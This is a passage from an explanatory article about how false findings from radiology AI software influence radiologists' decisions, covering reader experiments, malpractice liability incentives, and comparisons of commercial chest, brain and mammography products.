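Across all 45 normal images (combining the table's rows), the radiologists recommended a needless CT in about 28% of readings without AI and about 24% when AI results were kept. They missed about 11% of cancers without AI and about 7% with it. The wrong labels on 12 images caused many errors, but the right labels on the other 78 prevented more.

This balance depends on how often the experimenters made the AI wrong. A false "Abnormal" label raised the rate of needless CTs by 34.6 percentage points, while a correct "Normal" label lowered it by 12.4 points. If these effects stayed the same, the AI would increase needless CTs once it falsely flagged more than 26% of normal images:

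share of normal images falsely flagged at break-even = 12.4 / (34.6 + 12.4) = 26%

The sham AI flagged 18% of them. In the experiment with 19 mammogram readers, early CAD marked the mammograms of 82% of the women without cancer. Readers would presumably trust an AI less if it raised that many false alarms, so the calculation is only a rough guide. It suggests that a false AI finding is most persuasive when the system is right often enough to be useful.

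### How strong the evidence on deletion is

When the radiologists believed the AI result would be kept, they recommended CT for 86.0% of the falsely flagged normal radiographs, compared with 80.5% when they believed it would be deleted. Bernstein and colleagues report that this difference, about two readings out of 40, is statistically significant (p = 0.03).

McNemar's test, which is simpler, shows how much the p-value depends on the study's statistical model. It uses only the readings in which a radiologist gave different answers in the two conditions, and checks whether the changes went mainly in one direction. If the net change is two readings, the exact version of this test cannot give a p-value below 0.5. The study's model uses more information about how individual radiologists behaved, but with only five radiologists it also relies heavily on its assumptions.

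Radiologists agreed with correct AI results about as often when the results were to be kept as when they were to be deleted. For correct "Normal" labels, they agreed in 89.7% of readings when the result was to be kept and 90.7% when it was to be deleted. For correct "Abnormal" labels, the figures were 95.1% and 94.7%. If radiologists were reluctant to contradict an AI on record, they should have agreed more often when the result was to be kept. These comparisons rest on 390 readings per condition, and the radiologists disagreed with the AI often enough that an effect could have appeared.

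The unbalanced order of the sessions is a further weakness. Bernstein and colleagues randomised whether each radiologist had the keep or the delete condition first, but after the exclusion, three had started with keep and two with delete. Any change in their habits between the second and third sessions would therefore not fully cancel out.

### The claim about boxes

The evidence that a box reduces false positives is weaker still. The false-positive rate was 86.0% without a box and 80.5% with one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). The body of the paper calls this a non-significant trend, but its key points state that false positives decreased when the AI outlined the suspicious region. The abstract also reports that all three AI conditions produced significantly more errors than no AI, although the p-value for false positives with a box was 0.052.

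In the session with boxes, radiologists missed a smaller share of the four cancers that the AI had labelled normal (20.7% compared with 33.0%, p = 0.04). Those four images had no boxes, because the AI drew boxes only on images it called abnormal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, which they could then spend on the unmarked ones. But the box session always came last, after the radiologists had read every image three times over nearly a year, so a fourth reading alone could have produced the same improvement.

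Boxes did help when they surrounded a real tumour. The radiologists recommended CT for 97.8% of correctly flagged cancers with a box and 95.1% without one, although this comparison has the same problem with the order of sessions.

### Whether fear of a lawsuit explains the result

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists see agreeing with the AI as the legally safe choice once its result is on record. This is an assumption, because they did not ask the radiologists why they followed the AI, and nobody in the experiment could be sued.

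The study's data only partly fit the explanation of defensive medicine. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit would be expected to order a CT whenever there is doubt, even when the AI has called the image normal. Yet the radiologists missed more of the four mislabelled cancers when the AI result was to be kept than when it was to be deleted (33.0% compared with 26.7%). That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but it is about as large as the difference in false positives and is the opposite of what would be expected from defensive medicine.

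Embarrassment in front of colleagues would explain both. In the keep conditions, the experimenter told the radiologists that their answers would be kept alongside the AI's. The radiologists also saw a sample evaluation sheet that listed the AI's answers next to a radiologist's, with the mistakes in red. In the delete condition, the sheet's AI column read "not recorded". A radiologist who expected Atalay to review these sheets had a non-legal reason to avoid conspicuous disagreements with the AI.

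Separate evidence shows that some radiologists do worry about the legal risk of overruling AI. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists at a practice that reads scans remotely. All had access to commercial software that flags bleeding in the brain. Twenty-one of them (32%) said they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode an AI recommendation, and one wrote that the software "could potentially 'frame' me".

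Only two of the 65 said they trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression. At least some radiologists must therefore feel exposed when they overrule a system they don't believe. A radiologist could order a needless scan while fairly sure that the AI is wrong, although automation bias usually suggests misplaced trust. The survey does not show how often this happens, because its questions were about feelings, not particular cases.

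### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who overruled AI

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and their colleagues tested whether the legal worry is justified. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their first experiment, in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed a chest abnormality, and the delay in treatment led to the patient's death.

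The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the others, the AI had either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some participants also learned how often the AI made errors. For the brain bleed, the verdicts included the following:

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
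| AI also missed the bleed, with its error rate given | 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

A radiologist who overruled a correct AI did 17 percentage points worse than one who worked without AI. Agreeing with a wrong AI helped by only about 6 points. In the chest case, 78.7% of participants sided with the plaintiff when the AI had found the cancer, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), published in November by the news site Axios.

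Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong. This information produced the fall from 50% to 33% in the table. It could have weakened the radiologist's defence instead, since it makes the AI's agreement less impressive. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as infallible and become more forgiving of radiologists when they learn that it isn't.

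A radiologist who overruled an AI flag would want jurors to know the AI's false discovery rate, the share of its positive results that are wrong. Bettelheim reports that fewer jurors ruled against the physician after seeing error data. The effect may not be equally large in every kind of case, because a jury may react differently to a death from cancer than to a missed bleed.

The team's second experiment, published in March 2026, varied whether the radiologist read the scan once or twice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes 282 participants who read about the same missed brain bleed, on a scan the AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. That fell to 53% when the radiologist read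 it both before and after seeing the AI result. The lower figure is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when there was no AI, although the two studies asked somewhat different questions.

The participants read short written cases and did not sit through a trial. Most real malpractice claims are settled out of court, but lawyers and insurers try to predict what a jury would decide when they settle. The results could therefore still influence settlement amounts in cases where a clinician overruled an AI finding.

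Jurors' inexperience with medicine is probably not the whole explanation. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and whose patient was then harmed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants, German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts rely mainly on medical experts they appoint themselves, so physicians' opinions matter more there than those of lay people.

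The case concerned the dose of a chemotherapy drug. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. When the AI recommended standard care, German physicians gave an average of 6.03 to a colleague who accepted the advice and 5.31 to one who rejected it. American adults gave averages of 5.45 and 4.74 for the same two choices. When the AI recommended something other than standard care, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting it about equally.

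A physician who rejects standard-care advice also departs from standard care, so participants may have been punishing the unusual treatment as well as the disagreement with AI. A flag on an image also differs from a recommended dose. But a CT is an ordinary response to a possible lung nodule, so a radiologist who declines to order one after an AI flag is probably similar to the physician who rejected standard care.

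### Why the law can reward acting on a false finding

In every mock trial where the radiologist had overruled the AI, the AI had been right. This reflects how malpractice claims arise, because a patient has no reason to sue when a radiologist dismisses a false AI finding. If the finding was true, the patient may be badly harmed, and the AI result becomes evidence for the plaintiff. Courts therefore see almost only the cases in which overruling the AI was a mistake, even though it is usually correct.

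A radiologist who acts on a false finding runs much less risk. The patient has a scan, which turns out to be clear, and may well be relieved. The available figures on claims are consistent with this. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports an analysis of nearly 400,000 American malpractice cases, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved diagnostic errors, against 27.6% in other specialties. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* cites a British review in which most radiology claims alleged a missed or delayed diagnosis of a tumour.

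The decision rule that Agarwal and colleagues use shows how this affects a radiologist's decisions. Written for probabilities, it sets the threshold for acting at 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm:

threshold = 1 / (1 + harm of a miss relative to a false alarm)

In the brain bleed case, the AI's correct flag raised the share of verdicts against the radiologist from 56% to 73%, an increase of about 30%. If the harm a radiologist experiences from a miss rises in proportion to the chance of losing a lawsuit, the relative harm rises from 9 to 11.7 and the threshold falls from 10% to about 8%.

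A recorded flag might also make a patient more likely to sue. These experiments did not measure that effect, but suppose the two effects together triple the harm of a miss, from 9 to 27. The threshold then falls to 3.6%. In the screening example from the first section, just under 5% of AI flags were correct. If the mammograms offered no further evidence either way, a radiologist with a threshold of 3.6% would recall every flagged woman, while one with a threshold of 8% would recall none of them.

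Such a radiologist may have judged both the image and the AI correctly. The decision protects the radiologist, while patients and insurers bear most of the cost of the extra tests. In Penn State's account, Baird argues that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients face anxiety, discomfort and further tests as a result.

The professional bodies leave this incentive in place. The draft of the Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* states that British radiologists will remain legally responsible for interpreting images whether or not they use AI. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* likewise places responsibility and liability on practices and the physicians who use the software. There are few legal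 precedents. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports an Alabama case about a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended when those products injure patients. It also wants hospitals and insurers to be responsible for harm from AI that they require physicians to use. These laws might make physicians less afraid of AI, but not necessarily more willing to overrule it. A law that protected physicians who follow faulty advice, but not those who reject correct advice, would strengthen the incentive to agree with the AI.

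### The case against deleting AI results

If a permanent record makes radiologists defer to false findings, hospitals could delete the AI's output, and some already do not save it. In an interview on *The Reading Room Podcast* (Hall, 2026), Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital described software that assesses breast ultrasound images without access to the patient's history. It may recommend a biopsy of a mass that Bahl knows has been stable for a year. Bahl's group decided not to save the results, partly because its members would otherwise have had to explain in their reports when and why they disagreed with the software.

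Amy Patel of Liberty Hospital in Missouri said that her facility saves the output of its ultrasound AI, which helps it audit the software. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh added that companies update these programs so often that the same image may produce a different result a month later. Without the original output, nobody can prove what the AI reported at the time, and a patient whose cancer was missed could not find out whether the software had flagged it.

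Deleting AI results can hurt radiologists too. A hospital needs a record of the AI's flags and of what happened to the patients to tell a jury how often the flags are false. In the screening example, 99 of 104 flags were false, and a radiologist on trial for dismissing one of the other five would want the jury to know that. Without its own record, the hospital would have to rely on the manufacturer's figures, which may come from patients with a very different rate of disease.

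Patients also seem to want to know about disagreements between physicians and AI. *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* reports a survey in which 201 of 222 patients at one centre said physicians should fully explain why they had reached a different conclusion from the AI. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that American law on informed consent should require physicians to acknowledge when AI has played a meaningful part in a diagnosis. A short explanation of why a flag was false could satisfy patients and help defend the radiologist, but writing one for every false flag would take time.

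These are substantial drawbacks for a benefit of about two readings in 40, in an experiment with no real patients' files. A hospital might instead keep AI results for audit without putting every dismissed finding in the patient's record. The American College of Radiology (2026) approved a practice parameter along these lines at its annual meeting. The resolution text recommends that practices log when radiologists accept, reject or override AI results, but advises against permanently storing output that no qualified physician has incorporated into the reporting process. Bernstein and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and radiologists who expect a lawyer to obtain the log may feel just as exposed as if the result were in the file.

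## False AI findings from commercial software in brain and chest imaging

In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, a radiologist chose which AI results would be wrong. Commercial products make errors of their own, often on structures that look like disease. Kim and colleagues tested how nine radiologists responded to such errors. They used mdbrain, which an outpatient practice in Munich routinely uses to look for aneurysms on brain scans. The software had put false marks on ten of the 20 scans.

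### Why normal arteries resemble aneurysms

The scans were time-of-flight MR angiograms, which show flowing blood as bright without an injection of dye. A typical aneurysm appears as a small, round, bright bulge on the wall of an artery or where the artery forks.

A loop in a normal artery can look much like an aneurysm. Radiologists view the scan in thin slices, and a slice through the top of the bend shows a bright round spot beside the main vessel. An infundibulum is a funnel-shaped widening where a branch begins. A thin vessel continues from its tip, whereas an aneurysm ends blindly, but if that vessel is too fine to show up, only the bulge is visible. A perforator, a tiny artery that enters the brain tissue, looks like a bump on the parent artery when the scan shows only its first millimetre or two.

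A reader can often tell whether a small bump is an aneurysm by following the vessel through neighbouring slices or rotating a three-dimensional reconstruction. Ignoring every small bump would not be safe, because most unruptured aneurysms are small too. *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes of 45 aneurysms in its test scans, and 43 were no more than 7 mm across.

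### What residents and specialists did at the same sites

Kim and colleagues told the readers to look at the software's marks before the original images. For each segment of artery, readers rated an aneurysm as certainly absent, likely absent, likely present or certainly present. They also recommended either no follow-up, another MRI or a catheter angiogram, in which a doctor threads a tube into the arteries and injects dye. Each level of experience had three readers, so each group gave 30 ratings at the ten falsely marked sites.

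| Readers | "Certainly absent", without AI → with AI | MRI recommended | Catheter angiogram recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 19 → 7 | 9 → 21 | 1 → 1 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 → 14 | 7 → 9 | 4 → 3 |
| Neuroradiologists | 19 → 19 | 8 → 6 | 3 → 3 |

The residents, who had at most a year of neuroradiology experience, changed their answers most. The false marks did not make the neuroradiologists, who had 4 to 14 years in the field, more suspicious or more inclined to order tests.

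Most of the ratings that rose had been "certainly absent" without the software. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, false labels mostly swayed radiologists on images they already disagreed about. But a resident who rated a whole segment "certainly absent" may not have noticed the loop in it. Once the software marks the loop, the resident examines an unfamiliar bulge for the first time and may not know how to rule out an aneurysm.

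With the software's marks in view, residents left open some possibility of an aneurysm at 23 sites and recommended follow-up scans at 22. A rating of "likely absent" counted as leaving the possibility open, so residents presumably recommended some of those scans for aneurysms they thought unlikely.

The averages across all nine readers conceal most of this. Specificity stayed at 0.79 while sensitivity rose from 0.88 to 0.97, as if the software had found more aneurysms at no cost. Nearly all of the gain came from the residents, and so did the extra false alarms. The board-certified radiologists' specificity rose from 0.70 to 0.79 and the neuroradiologists' from 0.88 to 0.94, which offset the residents' fall. (None of these changes in specificity was statistically significant.)

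A false alarm anywhere on a scan lowers specificity. Half of the scans carried false marks, but the absence of marks elsewhere may have reassured the more experienced readers about bumps they would otherwise have reported, which could explain why specificity rose.

### Following up findings that the reader doubts

Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a positive AI finding for medicolegal reasons, even when they doubted it. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of a positive AI result, so a radiologist who disagrees has to justify that opinion to them.

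Some of the remarks about legal risk came from the more experienced readers, whose recommendations hardly changed in the experiment. The readers had no referring doctor to reassure and faced no risk of a lawsuit, so the experiment probably understates how many follow-up scans experienced radiologists would order in a clinic. Even when experience keeps them from accepting a false finding, they may still order the extra scan.

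The readers overwhelmingly agreed that the software's sensitivity mattered far more than its specificity, because a missed aneurysm can be fatal and a human can rule out false marks. They also warned that false findings could lead to invasive procedures, which can cause complications. In the experiment, though, the false marks did not lead to more recommendations for catheter angiograms (eight without the software and seven with it).

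### How far experience protects

Kim and colleagues conclude that very experienced readers resist false AI findings, and note that an earlier mammography experiment also found less automation bias among experienced readers. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on three people per group and ten sites. They found a significant change among residents and no significant change among neuroradiologists, but this does not show that the two groups differed from each other.

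In *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), three radiologists interpreted chest radiographs on which software had made some false marks. Two of them each adopted 8.3% of the false marks, and the third adopted 66.7%. Because there were only three readers, the third raised the group's average to 28%, which is not close to any individual's rate.

Di Noto and colleagues compared a junior radiologist with 2 years of neuroimaging experience and a senior radiologist with 13. They used a research model rather than a commercial product, and it made an average of 1.62 false marks per scan. The test included 63 people without an aneurysm. The senior radiologist correctly ruled out an aneurysm in all 63 without the software and in 62 with it. At the average rate, those 63 scans would have had about 100 false marks, so the senior radiologist accepted at most about one in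 a hundred.

The junior radiologist's specificity also barely changed, going from 71% to 68%, but the junior changed the answer for 20 of the 63 people. Eleven went from clear to suspected aneurysm when the software was available, and nine went the other way. The nine opposite changes suggest that much of the switching was ordinary inconsistency, so counting only the 11 harmful changes would probably overstate how often the software misled the junior.

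Several things may explain why this junior was harder to mislead than the residents in Munich. Di Noto and colleagues excluded patients with infundibula, which are among the structures most easily mistaken for aneurysms. Their software also made false marks so often that a reader had good reason to distrust it, whereas the Munich residents began with five scans on which the software was right. The junior also had more training and may have been more sceptical by nature.

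Inexperienced readers can also make too little use of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, the software reported 173 lung nodules on a set of radiographs. A senior radiologist reported 92, and so did not report at least 81 of the software's nodules. Two young radiologists found 52 and 54 nodules on their own, and 66 and 65 with the software. They adopted few of the false nodules and apparently passed over many real ones too.

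Years of practice are therefore only a rough guide to who will be misled. Familiarity with the specific feature that resembles disease probably matters more. A neuroradiologist who recognises an infundibulum has another explanation for the AI's mark, but might have no such advantage on a chest radiograph.

### What the residents' response would cost in practice

The residents recommended 12 more follow-up MRIs at 30 falsely marked sites, or 40 for every 100 false marks. The effect on patients depends on how many false marks the software makes. Kim and colleagues assume 18 true and 162 false flags per 1,000 people, which would lead to about 65 needless MRIs at the residents' rate. If the software also helped residents find the 31% of aneurysms they missed when reading alone, they would find about 6 more, with 11 or 12 needless scans for each.

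A more recent study suggests that some products do much better. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports that researchers at Northwell Health, an American hospital group, ran software from Aidoc on 3,856 CT angiograms. Radiologists had interpreted the same scans without seeing the software's results. When the software reported an aneurysm, it was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the radiologists. It also found 55 patients with aneurysms that the radiologists had not reported.

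These percentages imply roughly 166 true flags and 46 false ones. There were about 12 false flags per 1,000 scans, so readers who followed up 40% of them would order about 5 needless scans per 1,000. The 55 additional patients amount to about 14 per 1,000, so even a fairly suggestible reader might do more good than harm by taking such a product's flags seriously. However, CT angiograms differ from MR angiograms, and about 5% of these patients had an aneurysm, more than Kim and colleagues assumed. The Northwell radiologists also had no false flags to respond to, so the study measured the software's errors but not their effect on readers.

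### Four chest products and five radiologists

The largest of these reader studies, by Lemke and colleagues (2026), also at the Technical University of Munich, used chest radiographs from 1,200 consecutive patients. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience read every case five times, once alone and once with each of four commercial AI products, for a total of 30,000 readings. Sessions were two weeks apart. Because the patients were consecutive, the mix of healthy and diseased people was close to what these radiologists would see at work.

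None of the products consistently improved accuracy, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*. For fluid around the lung and for nodules, several radiologist-product pairings were less accurate than the radiologist alone because false positives increased. Four of the five radiologists nevertheless became more confident, and three read faster, saving a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case.

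The study compared 20 pairings on five kinds of finding, so a few would probably look worse by chance. Some findings counted as false may also have been correct, because the reference standard was the final clinical report, plus a CT scan only for patients who had had one.

Greater confidence could make false findings harder to catch. Di Noto and colleagues found that their junior radiologist was less confident about false aneurysms than about real ones, and argued that in a clinic, a senior colleague would have rechecked the doubtful cases. This works only if juniors recognise their doubts and ask for help. In some of Lemke and colleagues' pairings, radiologists with AI asked for senior review less often, which saves time when the AI is right but also removes a chance to catch its errors. The effect on further testing also varied, and in one pairing the radiologist recommended fewer CTs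 with AI.

### How much products differ

Ahmed Maiter and colleagues in Sheffield ran seven commercial products on the same chest radiographs from 5,235 consecutive primary care patients, 72 of whom had a lung cancer visible on the image. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) reports that the products' specificity ranged from 58.9% to 98.4%. Among the 5,163 patients without a visible cancer, that range implies about 2,120 false alarms from the least specific product and about 80 from the most specific.

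The seven products each produced between 10 and 2,039 more false positives than the radiologists' original reports. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Tools Show Wide Accuracy Gap in UK Study* reports that four of them also found fewer tumours than the radiologists had.

Differences this large between products can matter more than differences between readers. A radiologist who rejected 95% of the least specific product's false alarms would still send about 106 healthy patients for a CT, while a colleague who accepted every false alarm from the most specific product would send about 80. In practice, the first radiologist would probably soon become even more sceptical, and might then dismiss true findings too.

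Maiter and colleagues tested the products without human readers, so they did not measure how radiologists respond to false results. They predict that even experienced radiologists may be reluctant to overrule these results because of automation bias and concerns about accountability. The study also found poor agreement between the products about which patients to flag. Radiologists who have learned to recognise one product's usual mistakes may therefore have to learn a different set when their hospital changes supplier.

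Hospitals cannot use the comparison to avoid the worst product because the published results are anonymous, as the technology vendor RT Medical notes on its blog. Maiter and colleagues warn in AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* that hospitals may choose inferior devices if they lack comparative information, and anonymous results leave buyers with much the same problem.

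The same product can also be far more reliable for one finding than for another. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues (2024) ran InferRead DR Chest, one of the seven products, on radiographs from 1,506 patients at a German hospital. Where the software disagreed with the original report, two chest radiologists reviewed the radiographs, knowing what the software had found.

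| Finding | Patients flagged by the software | Flags the radiologists rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 248 | 173 (70%) |
| Fracture | 272 | 189 (69%) |
| Pneumonia | 422 | 256 (61%) |
| Fluid around the lung | 173 | about 6 (3%) |

(The numbers of flagged patients, and the six rejected flags for fluid, come from rounded percentages, so they are approximate.)

The software mistook the joint surfaces of the shoulder for fractures, and catheters and port needles for nodules. Kromrey and colleagues say that radiologists seldom mistake catheters or port needles for nodules, because they easily recognise them. The specialists rejected about two thirds of the flags for nodules, fractures and pneumonia, so they did not routinely defer to the software. But their decisions were also the reference standard, so the study counted any false flag they accepted as a true finding.

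A single level of trust in this software would be wrong for most of its output, because its accuracy varies by finding. A radiologist who had often been misled by its nodule results would still have little reason to doubt its fluid results. Other products show similar differences. In a comparison of four commercial tools that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported in 2023, 56% to 86% of the tools' positive results for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) were correct, compared with 40% to 50% for airspace disease, which includes pneumonia.

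### A pneumothorax on the wrong side

Clinicians can disbelieve an AI finding and still order tests because of it. Fulvio Cacciapuoti and colleagues describe such a case in the journal *Emergency Radiology*, according to RT Medical. An 81-year-old man had a routine chest radiograph after doctors implanted a pacemaker on his left side. Software reported a pneumothorax at the top of his right lung, but he did not have one. The care team disagreed with the software but still ordered more imaging and examined him again as a precaution.

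The team's main reason for doubt came from the pacemaker implantation, but the software analysed only the image and had no information about the operation. Pneumothorax follows about 1% to 2% of pacemaker implantations, usually because the needle that enters a vein under the collarbone also punctures the lining of the lung. The air therefore collects on the side of the implant.

The side made the finding unlikely but did not rule it out. Lo and Chen (2022), in *A rare complication after the implantation of a cardiac implantable electronic device*, write that pneumothorax on the side opposite the implant is uncommon and that a first radiograph may not show it. Munguti, Eliveha and Eid (2017), in *Contralateral Pneumothorax after the Implantation of a Dual Chamber Pacemaker*, describe an 85-year-old man who had chest pain the day after his operation. A CT showed that a pacemaker lead had pierced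 the wall of his heart and caused a pneumothorax on the right, opposite the implant.

False flags for pneumothorax are much more common than a pneumothorax on the side opposite an implant. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* reports a test on radiographs of patients lying on their backs. The software wrongly reported a pneumothorax in 19 of 340 half-chests that CT had shown to be clear (5.6%), and its sensitivity was 61%. If software with this accuracy checked the opposite side after 1,000 implantations, and one patient had a pneumothorax there, it would produce about 56 false flags and, on average, 0.6 true ones, so about 1% of its flags would be correct. On the side of the implant, where perhaps 15 patients in 1,000 have a pneumothorax, about one flag in seven would be correct.

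Under the decision rule that Agarwal and colleagues use, a 1% chance of pneumothorax can justify a test if missing one is at least 99 times as bad as taking an unnecessary image. That judgement is defensible when the test is another radiograph and the alternative is a punctured heart, but much less so when the test is invasive.

The team might have avoided the extra imaging if it could have identified what the software had mistaken for a pneumothorax. Radiopaedia, an online collection of radiology cases, has a radiograph of another patient with a new pacemaker in which a skin fold on the right looks like a pneumothorax. The edge of a real pneumothorax has to follow the lining of the lung, but the line of a skin fold can continue beyond the chest. A reader who can trace the line outside the chest has direct evidence that the finding is false, which is stronger evidence than the rarity of a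 pneumothorax on that side.

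## Mammography experiments that point in opposite directions

Radiologists have fewer ways to check a false AI finding on a mammogram than on a scan of the brain's arteries. Two experiments on how they respond to wrong AI advice about mammograms seem to conflict. In 2023, a German-led team found that radiologists at every level of experience did far worse when the AI was wrong than when it was right. In July 2026, a British team found that experienced screening readers recalled fewer healthy women when AI had falsely flagged their mammograms than when they read the same mammograms without AI.

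### Advice in the form of a BI-RADS category

On the BI-RADS scale (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), category 1 means a normal breast and category 2 means a harmless finding. Neither needs follow-up. Category 3 means "probably benign" and usually leads to another scan after some months. Category 4 means that cancer is possible and category 5 that it is very likely, and both normally lead to a biopsy.

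In the 2023 experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign a BI-RADS category to 50 mammograms. A sham AI system suggested a category for each one, and the radiologists could also display a heat map over the image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, some too high and some too low.

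The 11 "inexperienced" radiologists had read mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The 11 "moderately experienced" ones had done so for only 13 months, although AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives their overall experience as 5.4 years. The five "very experienced" radiologists had read mammograms for almost 11 years.

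| Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Upward bias when the AI's category was too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

On average, inexperienced radiologists correctly categorized about two of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, and very experienced radiologists between five and six. These figures combine suggested categories that were too low, which can lead a radiologist to miss a cancer, with ones that were too high, which are false AI findings and can lead to a needless scan or biopsy.

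The last column covers only the suggestions that were too high. A rating can rise by at most four steps, so a score of 4.0 is presumably a total over several mammograms, not the average rise on one. Inexperienced radiologists raised their ratings in response to false findings more than three times as much as very experienced ones did. But the standard deviation among the inexperienced radiologists was 1.8, so some were probably no easier to mislead than a typical radiologist in the middle group.

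### How much of the error came from the AI

Nobody in this experiment read the mammograms without AI, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge. The two accuracy columns cover different mammograms, and the gap between them combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated half of each set correctly on their own, right suggestions added 30 percentage points and wrong ones took away 30. If they would have rated only 30% correctly, right suggestions added 50 points and wrong ones took away 10. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the rest.

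The suggestions still had a strong influence. When the AI was right, radiologists with five months of practice did almost as well as colleagues with 11 years. They were very unlikely to have done this alone, so the AI must have contributed much of their accuracy. In the same press account, these radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a two. The AI was right on 38 of 50 mammograms, or 76%.

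It is harder to tell how much experience protects radiologists from wrong AI advice. Very experienced radiologists would have rated more of the 12 mammograms correctly without AI, so their better score under wrong advice partly reflects skill at reading mammograms rather than resistance to the AI. The scoring also counts a rating of 2 instead of 1 as an error. The woman would receive the same care in either case, so a 60-point fall in accuracy does not mean that needless tests rose by 60 points.

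In a later experiment by Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI and then with it, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. For 30% of the mammograms, the investigators secretly moved the AI's recommendation by one BI-RADS-like category, which made the error plausible. When the radiologists gave their own rating before seeing a wrong recommendation, they abandoned a correct rating in 61 of 180 readings (34%). When they saw the AI's recommendation first, they followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 (36%).

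An effect of about a third is well below the gap in Dratsch and colleagues' table, but more than twice the 14% that Küper and colleagues found among dermatologists who had started out right. The two most experienced radiologists in Milan followed the wrong recommendation in 30% of the readings where the AI came first, compared with 42% for the two least experienced. Two radiologists at each level are too few to show much about the effect of experience, but the results suggest that a wrong category can sway specialists.

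### Scored marks from a commercial product

The British experiment used a real product and its real errors. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 six weeks later with software from Lunit, while a camera tracked their eyes. The software gave each suspicious region a score out of 100 and displayed a mark on every region that scored 10 or more.

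The investigators chose the cases so that the software would often be wrong. It had flagged 26 cancers and missed 14, and it had falsely flagged 14 healthy women and cleared six. The reference standard was biopsy results or three years of follow-up.

The readers' median specificity on the 14 healthy women whom the software had falsely flagged rose from 21% without AI (three women cleared) to 39% with it (five or six). Their median sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the software had missed fell from 71% without AI (ten cancers found) to 39% with it (five or six).

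The changes were consistent across readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives p-values of 0.002 for sensitivity and 0.004 for specificity. If the test compared readers, as seems likely, nearly all ten must have changed in the same direction to produce values that small. But they all read the same 28 mammograms, and a different set might have given a different result.

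Even with AI, the typical radiologist recalled eight or nine of the 14 healthy women whom the AI had falsely flagged. Surprisingly, the radiologists had recalled more of these women, 11 of the 14, before they saw any flag. A summary in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) says that the radiologists handled the false flags well and maintained good specificity, which is too generous given how many healthy women they still recalled with AI.

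### Recalls fell for both groups of women

Sensitivity and specificity moved in opposite directions, but both changes mean that readers recalled fewer women.

| Women | Recalled without AI | Recalled with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 with a cancer the AI missed | 71% | 39% | −32 points |
| 14 healthy, falsely flagged by the AI | 79% | 61% | −18 points |

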